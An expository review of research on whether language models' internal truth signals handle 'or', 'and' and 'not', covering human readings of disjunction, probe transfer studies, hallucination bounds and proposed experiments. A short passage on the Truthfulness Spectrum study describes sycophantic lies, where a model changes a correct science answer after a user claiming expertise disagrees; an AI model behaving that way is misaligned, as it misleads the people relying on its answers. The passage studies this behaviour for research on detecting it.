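People read "either … or" as "one or the other but not both" much of the time. Nicolae, Petrenco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?*, tested this with 564 native speakers of English, French, Romanian, Russian and Greek. Participants saw a character make a guess, such as that a woman would bring a bouquet or balloons to a party. They then saw a picture of her with both and said whether the guess was right. For the simple word for "or", between 20% and 54% of answers were "No", depending on the language. For eight of the nine longer forms like "either … or", between 60% and 75% were "No".

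About 80% of participants gave the same answer every time, so the ambiguity comes mostly from differences between readers. *Unsaid thoughts* (Lobina, Demestre and colleagues, 2022) defends the common view that the basic meaning of "or" is inclusive and that listeners add "not both" from context. The datasets use the inclusive meaning, but many English speakers would disagree with the label on about one in twelve independent disjunctions.

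### Combining intermediate results

To judge a compound statement, a model has to look up two facts, keep both results and combine them. Poulis and colleagues studied how truth directions cope as the number of such steps grows. They used city statements, so that the facts stayed equally familiar while the task became harder. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Training data for the probe | AUROC |
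|---|---|---|
| Two city facts joined by "and" | same task | near 1 |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", two cities listed | same task | near 1 |
| The same kind of claim, five cities listed | same task | 0.82 |
| The same kind of claim, five cities listed | two-city lists | 0.57 |

The drop appeared once the list had three cities and the model had to count, and adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. Truth also became readable later in the network for the counting tasks than for single facts or conjunctions. The limit appeared in all four Llama and Gemma models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

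Arithmetic shows the same decline. A probe trained on equations with one operation did well on new one-operation equations, much worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on equations with three. Even after training on two operations, the AUROC on three stayed below 0.65. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable when the model recalls facts but unreliable when it has to compute and store intermediate results. They add that the harder statements are also longer, so they cannot rule out an effect of length.

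They did not test "or", and their conclusion is hard to extend to it. A two-clause disjunction needs as many lookups and combinations as a conjunction, and their probes worked well on conjunctions. At layer 25, the probe's direction even accounted for more of the variation among conjunctions (29%) than among single facts (17%), compared with 1% for the five-city lists. The number of steps therefore cannot explain the gap by itself.

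One false clause is enough to make an "and" statement false, just as one true clause is enough to make an "or" statement true. These shortcuts could explain why "or" is harder only if models notice false clauses more readily than true ones, which leads back to the strict rule.

Some evidence suggests that the combining step is harder for "or". *OrLog* (2026) describes a system that leaves the logic of a search query to a separate reasoning program instead of having the language model reason through the whole query. The gains were largest on simple "A or B" queries, with both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On "A and B" queries, the precision of the top result rose by about 0.02 or less. The paper's interpretation is that models struggle to balance alternatives when only one has to hold. In a search, though, the model also has to rank many candidates, so the difficulty may differ from that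 of judging a single statement.

### An odd thing to assert

Someone who knows that Paris is in France would not normally say that it is in France or Spain. Saying "A or B" suggests that the speaker does not know which is true, which linguists call an ignorance inference. The usual explanation, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, is that cooperative speakers give all the relevant information they have, so a speaker who knew that A was true would say A instead of "A or B".

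*The ups and downs of ignorance* (Degano, Marty and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly people object when a speaker breaks this convention. Participants saw three open boxes and a closed "mystery box", and knew that the closed box had the same contents as one of the open ones. A character who also knew this said, "The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball." In one condition, every open box held a yellow ball and at least one also held a blue ball, so the character could be sure of yellow, and blue was still possible. Participants accepted the sentence as readily as clearly true ones. In another, every open box held a yellow ball and none held a blue one. More than half the participants then judged the sentence wrong, although its first half was certainly true.

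The true one-subject disjunctions have the same structure as the second condition. "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat' or 'seven'" joins a claim known to be true with one known to be false. The datasets label it true, but many people would object if someone who knew the answer said it. Such sentences are probably also rare in training text, though none of these studies counted them. A model could have learned from human writing to treat them as wrong, or it could have seen too few to learn to judge them.

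People show a similar reluctance in reasoning tasks. In logic, "A or B" follows from A, whatever B is. Cruz, Over and Oaksford (2017), in *The elusive oddness of or-introduction*, report that people have traditionally endorsed this inference less often than other valid inferences from a single premise. But people readily accept it when the instructions ask about probability. Cruz and colleagues therefore favour a pragmatic explanation, that the conclusion is valid but odd to state.

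In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out that "tariffs on France will rise" logically entails "tariffs on either France or some other European countries will rise". But readers of the second statement would infer that the other countries might face a rise, which nothing supports. Chan and colleagues argue that language models' human-like readings help catch such misleading claims, and that training should not push models to conform strictly to formal logic. On that view, some of the "errors" on disjunctions may be reasonable responses to a misleading sentence.

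The oddness of "or" might even produce the strict rule, in which "or" is read as "and". Some children accept "The boy ate the apple or the pear" only if he ate both. In *Conjunctive Disjunctions*, Marty and Nicolae ran three experiments with adult speakers of English and French, and some of the adults did the same when the task made a disjunction very awkward to say. This suggests that people can read "or" as "and" to make sense of an odd sentence. That may not fully explain the children's reading, because Bleotu and colleagues conclude from work on Romanian that the "and" reading is a genuine interpretation during development, though not the dominant one.

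There is reason to doubt that this explains the models' scores. Adults object to an "or" statement with one true clause mainly when a particular speaker is describing something the speaker can see. When they only have to match a sentence to a picture, they generally accept such a statement, according to Marty and Nicolae. The prompts used by Long and colleagues are more like the picture task, because they present a statement with no speaker.

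The evidence on whether language models draw ignorance inferences is also mixed. Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, described the mystery boxes to older models in words and compared the probabilities of the answers "good" and "bad". GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70B and two versions of Mixtral accepted the "or" statement less often when the box could not contain the blue ball than when it could, as people do. Mistral-7B-Instruct accepted it in both cases.

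A later version of Mistral-7B was among the better models on disjunctions in Long and colleagues' experiment, which fits the idea that ignorance inferences cause the errors. But Llama-3.1-70B did best, and its predecessor Llama-2-70B matched people's responses to plain disjunctions most closely. Either Llama's behaviour changed between versions, or a model can draw an ignorance inference and still recognise that the statement is true.

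### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The cheapest experiment needs no new data. Researchers could take the existing answers and count how often a model says "True" for each combination of clauses. Marty and Nicolae describe a simpler version from research on children, which compares statements with one and two true clauses. Separating the two orders and adding statements with no true clause would give these predictions:

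| Explanation | Both true | Only first true | Only second true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inclusive reading | True | True | True | False |
| Strict rule | True | False | False | False |
| Always answers "True" | True | True | True | True |
| Last clause only | True | False | True | False |
| Averaging | True | depends on cut-off | depends on cut-off | False |
| Exclusive reading | False | True | True | False |
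| Trouble combining results | errors | errors | errors | errors |
| Oddness of "or" | mixed | often False | often False | False |

The first column has to come from independent disjunctions. The 500 existing disjunctions about general facts should include about 43 with two true clauses, which is enough to distinguish a model that rejects nearly all of those 43 from one that accepts nearly all of them.

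Several explanations predict many "False" answers when only one clause is true, and changing the context would help to separate them. A prompt could say that Ana has forgotten the details but remembers that "carne" means "meat" or "seven", and then ask whether Ana is right. Nicolae and colleagues used guesses because nobody expects a person who is guessing to know the answer. If the errors occur because "or" sounds odd from someone who knows the answer, accuracy should rise sharply with such prompts, but it should hardly change if the model applies a strict rule whatever the context.

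Rewording the statements would test whether the difficulty comes from the word "or" or from the logic of disjunction. In the format that Poulis and colleagues used for counting, a disjunction can be written as "At least 1 of the following cities is in France: Paris, Berlin". The matching conjunction, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Berlin", is almost the same length. If the gap between "and" and "or" disappeared in this format, that would suggest the word is the cause. If the gap remained, the cause would more likely be how the model combines the two results.

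Tests of this kind need to control for length. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark for deductive reasoning, already used "or" in its problems, and an extension added "and". This made the problems longer, so the extension also included problems with the same amount of extra text but no "and". Across six models, using "and" rather than other text of the same length changed accuracy by −1.0 points on average (95% interval −2.9 to +0.9). The problems state all their premises, so the result doesn't show whether the choice of word matters when a model has to recall the facts.

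Ranking "and" and "or" statements together by their probe scores would show whether a probe on hidden states only averages the clauses. Such a probe would give both forms the same score whenever exactly one clause is true, although the "or" statement is then true and the "and" statement false. Plotting the scores would also help, because averaging predicts three clusters, for two, one and no true clauses, while a judgement of the whole statement would give two.

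Researchers could also transplant hidden states between runs, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto. *France or Spain or Germany or France* used the same technique to study how models link repeated disjuncts to their context, so it works on "or" sentences. One run could contain the false "Paris is in Italy or in Spain" and another the true "Paris is in France or in Spain". If the model uses both clauses, transplanting the state at "France" into the first run should make the statement look true at the full stop. If the model relies mostly on the last clause, that transplant should have much less effect than the same change to the second country.

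## Is the blur in the model, or in the probe that reads it?

A probe trained on single clauses may do badly on "or" statements because the model doesn't represent whether those statements are true, or because it represents this along a direction the probe doesn't use. Poor transfer alone doesn't show which. In the counting experiment by Poulis and colleagues, the model contained information that a probe trained on five-city lists could read but one trained on two-city lists could not.

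Good accuracy on "or" statements can mislead too, because a probe can classify them all correctly by detecting a matching pair, such as Paris and France, and ignoring the word "or". The same probe would wrongly classify "It is the case neither that Paris is in France nor that Lyon is in Spain" as true, because it contains a matching pair. Testing on "or" statements alone cannot reveal this error.

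Only two of the experiments below, the LessWrong replication and a series of tests using Contrast-Consistent Search, include results for "or" statements. The others apply to "or" only by analogy.

### Training probes on "and" and "or" statements

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free method that failed on negation in LLaMA-30B, trains a probe on pairs of opposite claims. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear CCS probe as a flat boundary that lies as nearly as possible midway between the two hidden states of each pair. Many boundaries meet that condition. Schouten and colleagues cite a proof by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that, for any CCS probe, a probe for an arbitrary feature can have the same training loss.

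One researcher ran about 500 evaluations to see whether CCS works on compound statements. The material came from the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, each of which has several correct and incorrect answers. The researcher made 1,634 statements with a single answer, 1,564 with two answers joined by "and", and 1,591 with two joined by "or", half of them true in each set. The prompts included worked examples and ended with "True" or "False", and the probes read layer 40 of 80 in two Meta models. These are the accuracies in percent:

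| Model | Tested on | CCS trained on single answers | CCS trained on "and" | CCS trained on "or" | Random direction | Logistic regression, same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | single answers | 76 | 61 | 72 | 60 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | "and" | 75 | 62 | 67 | 58 | 97 |
| Llama 2 70B | "or" | 64 | 56 | 62 | 56 | 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | single answers | 76 | 74 | 74 | 65 | 98 |
| Llama 3 70B | "and" | 75 | 75 | 76 | 57 | 97 |
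| Llama 3 70B | "or" | 61 | 58 | 60 | 55 | 97 |

Random directions score above 50%, presumably because the labels determine which end of a direction counts as "true". On "or" statements, CCS scored at most eight points higher than random directions.

Logistic regression, which does use labels, was right on 97% of "or" statements in both models, almost as often as on single answers. If that figure is sound, the hidden states contained nearly all the information needed to classify the "or" statements. But the researcher's write-up doesn't explain how the test questions were kept out of the training data. This matters because each hidden state has 8,192 numbers and there were only about 1,600 statements of each form, so a probe could have memorised much of its training set. It could also have reached 97% by detecting a correct answer anywhere in the sentence.

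The most informative results are from Llama 3 70B, where a CCS probe trained only on "or" statements was right on 76% of "and" statements and 74% of single answers, but only 60% of "or" statements. The probe had found a direction that works better for the other forms than for "or". Together with the logistic regression score, this suggests that most of the information about "or" lies along a different direction. The evidence is limited because it comes from six training runs for each kind of probe and one source of questions.

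The researcher concluded that probes for Llama 2 70B were unlikely to transfer between single answers and compound statements in either direction. The average accuracies suggest somewhat better transfer, since the probe trained on single answers was the best CCS probe on all three forms. But the probes often succeeded on different questions. Of the questions that probes trained on single answers got completely right, probes trained on "and" statements got only 36% completely right, and probes trained on "or" statements got 32%. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 78% and 51%.

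The researcher blames the poor "or" results on the two readings of "or", inclusive and exclusive. This ambiguity could matter more here than in one-subject disjunctions, because a TruthfulQA question can have two correct answers. But logistic regression did well with the same labels.

One proposed remedy is to add the rules for compound probabilities to the probe's training objective. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's outputs for two clauses, its output for "and" should be p₁p₂, and its output for "or" should be p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. These rules hold only for independent clauses. Suppose a Spanish word means either "meat" or "seven", each with probability 0.5. The probability of "meat or seven" is then 1, but the formula gives 0.75. Answers to the same question are rarely independent, so these rules could train the probe towards wrong values.

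### Why is "and" such good training data?

The LessWrong replication, *how well do truth probes generalise*, also tested how well its probes transfer between datasets. It measured recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 of Llama-2-13b-chat onwards, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% on unfamiliar datasets, and the best recovered 92.8%. On a hard dataset, a probe can score well on this measure without doing better than chance. If the best probe is right 60% of the time, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, recovers 83%.

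Marks and Tegmark's set of city statements joined by "and" was the best training data on average across methods and layers. It did far better than the other datasets from the same source, including the city statements joined by "or". The post's author and Marks both called this surprising, and Marks guessed in a comment that conjunctions might help a probe find truth rather than just correct recall of a single fact.

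Another possible reason is that the post's author mixed the single-clause datasets from this source with their negations, but not the compound ones. Marks suspected that the mixing made the single-clause datasets worse for transfer. The mixing cannot explain why "and" did better than "or", because neither was mixed with negations.

The number of true clauses doesn't explain the difference in transfer either. True conjunctions in this dataset have two true clauses and false ones have 0.83 on average, a gap of 1.17. True disjunctions have 1.17 on average and false ones have none, which is the same gap. The two datasets mirror each other, and the post uses the same probing methods on both, so the difference in transfer must come largely from how the model processes the two kinds of sentence. The poor transfer is therefore partly due to the model, even if its hidden states contain the missing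 information.

### The case for separate truth signals

Models may have no general truth signal for a probe to miss. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that models probably have several truth signals, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". They had three small open models answer questions from seven datasets: three of general knowledge, two of mathematics, one of biology and one of reading comprehension. Another language model graded the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was correct from the hidden state at its end.

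Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but in most other pairings the transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the target dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5. The main exception was TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets whose probes had a cosine above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the numbers in each hidden state. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

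They also tried to improve transfer by training on six datasets and testing on the seventh. Performance still dropped substantially, and a more complex classifier made up of 16 small networks did no better. Finally, they used labels from the target dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six other probes, but it still performed worse than a probe trained directly on the target.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, much smaller than the angle between two random directions in this model. The probes also predicted whether the model's own answer was right, rather than classifying ready-made statements. Some features that predict success on a mathematics problem, such as its length, may be irrelevant to a biology question. Some of the difference between tasks could therefore come from signs of difficulty rather than from truth.

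Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reach a similar conclusion from single claims about cities, medicines and word meanings. They compared three binary probes, including TTPD. All three had moderate scores on their training topic and did worse on the other topics. But in many of the errors, the probe labelled a claim about an invented thing true or false with high confidence, when the test counted it as neither. A binary probe can therefore do badly on this test and still separate true claims from false ones well.

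Their evidence that truth and falsehood are not opposites is more relevant to "or". If both signals lay on a single line, the separate probes for true and false claims would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The measured cosines were less negative, especially for the probe that transferred best. The researchers also calculated an effective rank for each pair of directions, which is 1 if the directions lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It was 1.93 for their best probe.

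Such an asymmetry could make "or" harder than "and", for instance if false clauses leave a stronger trace than true ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test this because they deliberately left out compound statements. They did find that Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often when asked directly. The same model was among the three weakest on disjunctions in the experiment by Long and colleagues. A bias towards "false" could explain this if it made the model reject true disjunctions.

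Their method would need changes before it could handle compound statements. It uses every token in a sentence and is trained on the assumption that a sentence belongs to a category if at least one token shows the signal for that category, which is the same logic as "or". In a statement with one true and one false clause, signals for both truth and falsehood could appear, and the correct label would depend on whether the clauses were joined by "and" or "or".

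### The case for a shared signal

Two probes can be nearly perpendicular even if their tasks share a truth signal. Suppose that the direction separating true from false in task i is

wᵢ = g + sᵢ,

where g is common to all tasks and sᵢ belongs to task i alone. Let all these parts be perpendicular to each other, with a length of 1.5 for g and 4.5 for each sᵢ. True statements lie at wᵢ and false ones at −wᵢ, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The cosine between the directions for any two tasks is then

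1.5² / (1.5² + 4.5²) = 0.1,

which is an angle of about 84 degrees. A probe trained on one task has an AUROC of nearly 1 on that task. Its performance on a new task improves if its direction is an average over several tasks, because the shared parts add up while the others point different ways:

| Direction of the probe | AUROC on a new task |
|---|---|
| One other task | 0.75 |
| Average of 6 tasks | 0.91 |
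| Average of 40 tasks | 0.97 |
| g alone | 0.98 |

In this invented example, six tasks are not enough to match a probe trained on the target, and no weighted sum of the six directions does better than their average. Azizian and colleagues observed the same kinds of failure. Their results therefore show that each task has a large component of its own, but they don't rule out a component shared across tasks.

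Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had already tried training on many more datasets. They began by repeating the usual failure. A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA items, but only 54% of the time on eight other datasets. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested on the same eight, which belonged to three tasks missing from the training data. For LLaMA2-7b-chat, these are the accuracies:

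| Method | Average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 65% |
| Logistic regression probe | 69% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 70% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 78% |

The difference-of-means probe reached 74% in LLaMA2-13b-chat and 77% in Mistral-7B. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This is to be expected if the aim is to average out what is peculiar to each task, since more examples of the same task don't help with that. These scores are far below the near-perfect ones on simple statements. When Liu and colleagues included training examples from every test dataset, logistic regression's accuracy rose to 79%, so some of the signal remained specific to the datasets.

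Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right. In their view, a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work everywhere to some that work for one kind of claim. They wrote or adapted statements of five types:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
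- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information"

They added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model changes its answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise gives a different answer. In the other kind, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one.

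In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the others, but their AUROC on both kinds of lie was only about 0.55. A probe trained on the dishonest-person prompts scored about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best separate probe. So there was a direction that worked in every domain, but training on one domain at a time had not found it.

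A jointly trained probe can do well on every task it was trained on even if the tasks share no signal. If we remove g from the invented example, the seven tasks have seven perpendicular directions and nothing in common. The sum of these directions still has an AUROC of 0.99 on each of the seven tasks, but 0.5 on an eighth. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the domains it was trained on, so it could be such a sum. Liu and colleagues tested on tasks that were not in the training data, so their 70% is better evidence of a shared signal.

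Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and their steering experiment supports this. They pushed the hidden states of Llama-8B along various directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one. Most of the specific directions raised the ratio of the two probabilities slightly, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction lowered it because it also contains variation related to sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions.

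To find directions specific to one domain, the researchers removed the general ones from the hidden states and then trained new probes on what remained. These probes still did well in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. The model therefore holds some information about truth that is useful for only one kind of claim. For the strongest general direction, accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test involving insider trading. Logical claims are the closest of these domains to compound statements, but the study has no separate results for "or".

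Ying and colleagues also explain why ordinary cosines can mislead. Their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, out of 8,192, so two probes can give almost the same scores and still have a low cosine if their weights differ in dimensions where the data hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it, which makes the cosine equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of datasets, this weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Such a close relationship is less surprising if one of the probes is nearly perfect on the test data, because a probe whose scores correlate with it will usually do well too. But the result is still a good reason not to infer separate truth signals from low cosines alone.

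If these results carry over to logical form, training a probe on affirmative, negated, "and" and "or" statements together would probably make it work on all four. Such a probe would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model has one truth signal for all of them. A better test is to leave "or" out of the training data, as Long and colleagues did. If the assumptions behind the 66% minimum for their t_G probe hold, the signal is at least partly shared at a layer where the model has already processed a question about the statement.

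### Instructions and context move the direction

Asking a model to judge a statement sharply rotates its truth direction, but Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded questions led to closely aligned directions. Asking also improved some kinds of transfer. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to statements about cities when the model read bare text. When the prompt asked for a judgement, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.96 across affirmative statements, negated statements and conjunctions.

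A model does not particularly need to work out whether a whole "or" statement is true when it reads the bare text, and it might do so only when asked. If so, the bare-text probes that Bao and colleagues used would underestimate what the model can represent. Asking does not always solve the problem, though, since probes still failed to transfer to the harder counting tasks.

The clauses of a compound statement are also context for each other. Schouten and colleagues studied how a premise affects the truth score of the claim that follows it. One of their examples asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises describe New York as being in the northern hemisphere and December as a winter month there, and the prompt calls each premise either "correct" or "incorrect". The claim is an answer to the question, either December or June. These are the average probabilities that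 logistic regression probes gave to claims of this kind in Llama-2-7B:

| Context of the claim | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting premises, called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting premises, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting premises, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting premises, called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

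The probes respond to context even if their training data had none. But calling a supporting premise incorrect made the claim more probable than it was without any premise, which should not happen. The scores lie somewhere between what we would expect from accepting that the premise is incorrect and what we would expect from ignoring the label and relying on existing knowledge.

Irrelevant context also had a large effect. For the probe trained without premises, an unrelated premise moved the score about 90% as far as a relevant one, and random characters moved it as far as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters and cut that of unrelated premises by about a third. A probe trained on single clauses may have the same problem with compound statements, where one clause follows an unrelated one. This would affect both "and" and "or", so it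 could explain poor transfer in general better than it explains the gap between them.

One-subject disjunctions might be affected more, because their clauses contradict each other. A speaker who says that "carne" means "seven" or "meat" asserts neither meaning. But if the model treats the first clause as a premise, "seven" will count against "meat". The conjunctions and the disjunctions of independent clauses join separate claims, so they avoid this conflict. Marks found poor transfer with those disjunctions too, so the conflict cannot be the whole explanation.

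Schouten and colleagues also changed the hidden states in Llama-2-13B. When they pushed correct premises towards "false", the scores of claims that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of claims that the premises contradicted rose. The model therefore seems to use the truth signal of one sentence when it evaluates the next, which is roughly what combining two clauses would require.

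Truth directions with and without context converge at different layers in different models. Adarsh and colleagues prompted each model to support or refute a claim and took the difference between the hidden states just before the response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the directions started to converge around layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. In two smaller models, they were closest between layers 20 and 25. The two directions never completely coincided. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it.

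Context also usually moved the true and false states further apart. In the final layer of the Llama model, the average squared distance grew by 1% to 34%, depending on the dataset. Adarsh and colleagues did not divide this distance by the spread within each group, so a larger distance does not necessarily mean cleaner separation. The changes also did not consistently correspond to changes in the probability of the model's answers.

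The layers at which the directions converge give another reason to suspect that Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at too early a layer. They tested transfer to "or" at layer 12. If a second clause affects the truth direction the way a passage does, the directions for single and compound statements would still have been converging at that layer.

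## Does weak separation explain hallucination on logically complex claims?

Weak separation could lead to hallucination. If a model forms no clear internal signal of whether a claim containing "not" or "or" is true, it could state a false version of the claim, or agree with it when a user states it.

Weak separation can't be the main cause of hallucination in general. Models separate true from false almost perfectly in affirmative claims about well-known facts, yet they still give false answers to simple questions, such as where somebody was born. At most, weak separation could explain the extra errors that come with logical words.

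### Errors that no facts could excuse

Language models can give answers that are wrong whatever the facts are. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* reports that Llama-2-70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, call such errors strong hallucinations. A model strongly hallucinates a claim if it gives the claim a probability far from any the claim could have in a logically possible world.

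For negation, the constraint is

P(not A) = 1 − P(A).

The same axioms of probability set limits for the other two connectives:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

These limits hold whether or not the clauses are independent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "'carne' means 'meat'" and 0.05 to "'carne' means 'seven'". Its probability must then be between 0.9 and 0.95 for the "or" statement, and between 0 and 0.05 for the "and" statement. If it assigns 0.3 to the "or" statement, we can identify the mistake without knowing Spanish.

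A model can wrongly accept an "or" statement without breaking these rules. If it gives each of two false clauses a probability of 0.4, it may consistently give their disjunction up to 0.8, and so accept it. But a model that accepts a clause and then rejects a disjunction containing it is always inconsistent. Long and colleagues' overall score of 53% for Llama-3.1-8B on disjunctions counts both kinds of error together. A model can also follow the rule for negation and still be wrong, for example by giving 0.9 to "Paris is in Spain" and 0.1 to its negation.

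Asher and Bhar go further and argue that language models are bound to hallucinate in this sense. A language model spreads its probability over strings of words. The probabilities of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should add up to 1, but they add up to less if any other string has some probability. Logical truths, such as sentences of the form "not (Q and not Q)", should also each have a probability of 1, but all the strings have to share a total of 1.

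The argument depends on treating the probability of writing a sentence as a degree of belief in it. That is questionable, because a well-informed writer could know many true sentences and still be unlikely to write any given one next. If researchers ask for "True" or "False" and compare only those two answers, the probabilities can add up to 1. Similarly, Asher and Bhar found that after extra training on question answering, the larger of their older BERT and RoBERTa models perfectly answered yes-or-no questions about contexts such as "there was no red car". So the proof doesn't show that a model must misjudge negated claims when asked about them.

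String probability tracks truth better for "and" than for "or", however. A text can never be more probable than its opening words, so adding "and Lyon is in France" to "Paris is in France" makes the text less probable. This is the right direction, because a conjunction is never more likely to be true than either of its clauses. Adding "or Lyon is in Spain" also makes the text less probable, even though the claim is at least as likely to be true as before. If a model judged claims partly by the probability of their text, adding an "or" clause would therefore push its judgment in the wrong direction. Nobody seems to have tested whether this contributes to the gap between the two forms.

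### Taking the logic out of the model

In Asher and Bhar's remedy, the model processes only the affirmative version of a text, and a rule outside the model handles the "not". To complete "The capital of France is not …", for instance, their method first gets the model's best completions of "The capital of France is …". If these are Paris with 0.8, Toulouse with 0.15 and Marseille with 0.05, the rule subtracts each value from 1, giving 0.2, 0.85 and 0.95, so Marseille ranks highest. The new values add up to 2, which is fine because several of the negated sentences can be true together.

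In a test on 2,926 sentences with a missing word, RoBERTa-large filled in the same word with and without "not" in 1,038 of them, and in 743 after the extra training on question answering. With the rule, the count was zero, but this is less impressive because reversing the order of the top five completions guarantees that the first choice changes.

Their tests on inference are more informative. The model has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, where one or both contain a negation. These are the accuracies in percent on negated versions of two standard datasets, RTE and SNLI:

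| Model and dataset | Model alone | With the rule | Rule given correct affirmative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RTE | 71 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama-2-7B, SNLI | 43 | 72 | 96 |
| Llama-2-7B trained on affirmative examples, SNLI | 46 | 73 | 96 |

On SNLI, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was only 12% when the premise alone was negated, and the rule raised it to 67%, so mishandled logic evidently caused many of the errors. But the rule reaches 96% when it starts from correct judgements of the affirmative versions, so most of the remaining errors come from the model's mistakes on those versions. In another part of the experiment, the model wrote faulty chains of reasoning in about 12% of cases. Correcting the logic did not raise the scores, because the valid chains also led to wrong answers.

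*OrLog*, the search system that leaves the logic to a separate program, applies a similar idea to "and" and "or". For a query such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums", it prompts the model about each condition separately and compares the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". Its gains were largest on "or" queries, so the models must have had usable information about the separate conditions but failed to combine it when judging the whole query. This is consistent with a weakness in handling "or", but it doesn't show that the weakness is in the truth signal.

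### How often does "not" still cause errors?

In 2023, *Language models are not naysayers* reported that larger models of the time were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. That trend has not held in all newer families. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had answered the first question correctly gave the same answer to the second:

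| Model | Same answer to the negated question |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

Within the Gemma family, the larger models did better. When the answer changed, it was of the right type in 87% to 98% of cases, so the models named another city rather than something irrelevant. The models had to write an answer instead of judging a finished statement, so "Madrid" here counts as a falsehood that the model itself produced.

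Across the six open models, a model repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident in that answer, so the errors do not look like the result of a weak signal. If the problem were that nothing marked "Madrid" as wrong, better knowledge of Spain's capital should help the model exclude it.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside four of the models. In Gemma 3 12B, the word "not" shifts the hidden state at the end of the question in a similar direction regardless of topic. Subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases where the model had handled "not" correctly. The shift seems to work by weakening the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthening an alternative the model often gives, such as "Paris". When the association between Spain and Madrid is very strong, the weakening is not enough to prevent the answer "Madrid".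 The study did not measure a truth signal, so the model might still represent the answer as false after writing it.

Negation also causes errors when models judge existing text. For *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) inserted "not" into answers, dialogue replies and summaries to reverse whether each was true. They kept 1,950 pairs of original and negated texts and asked models with 4 to 8 billion parameters whether each text contained a hallucination. With negation, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 55% on question answering and from 78% to 45% on dialogue.

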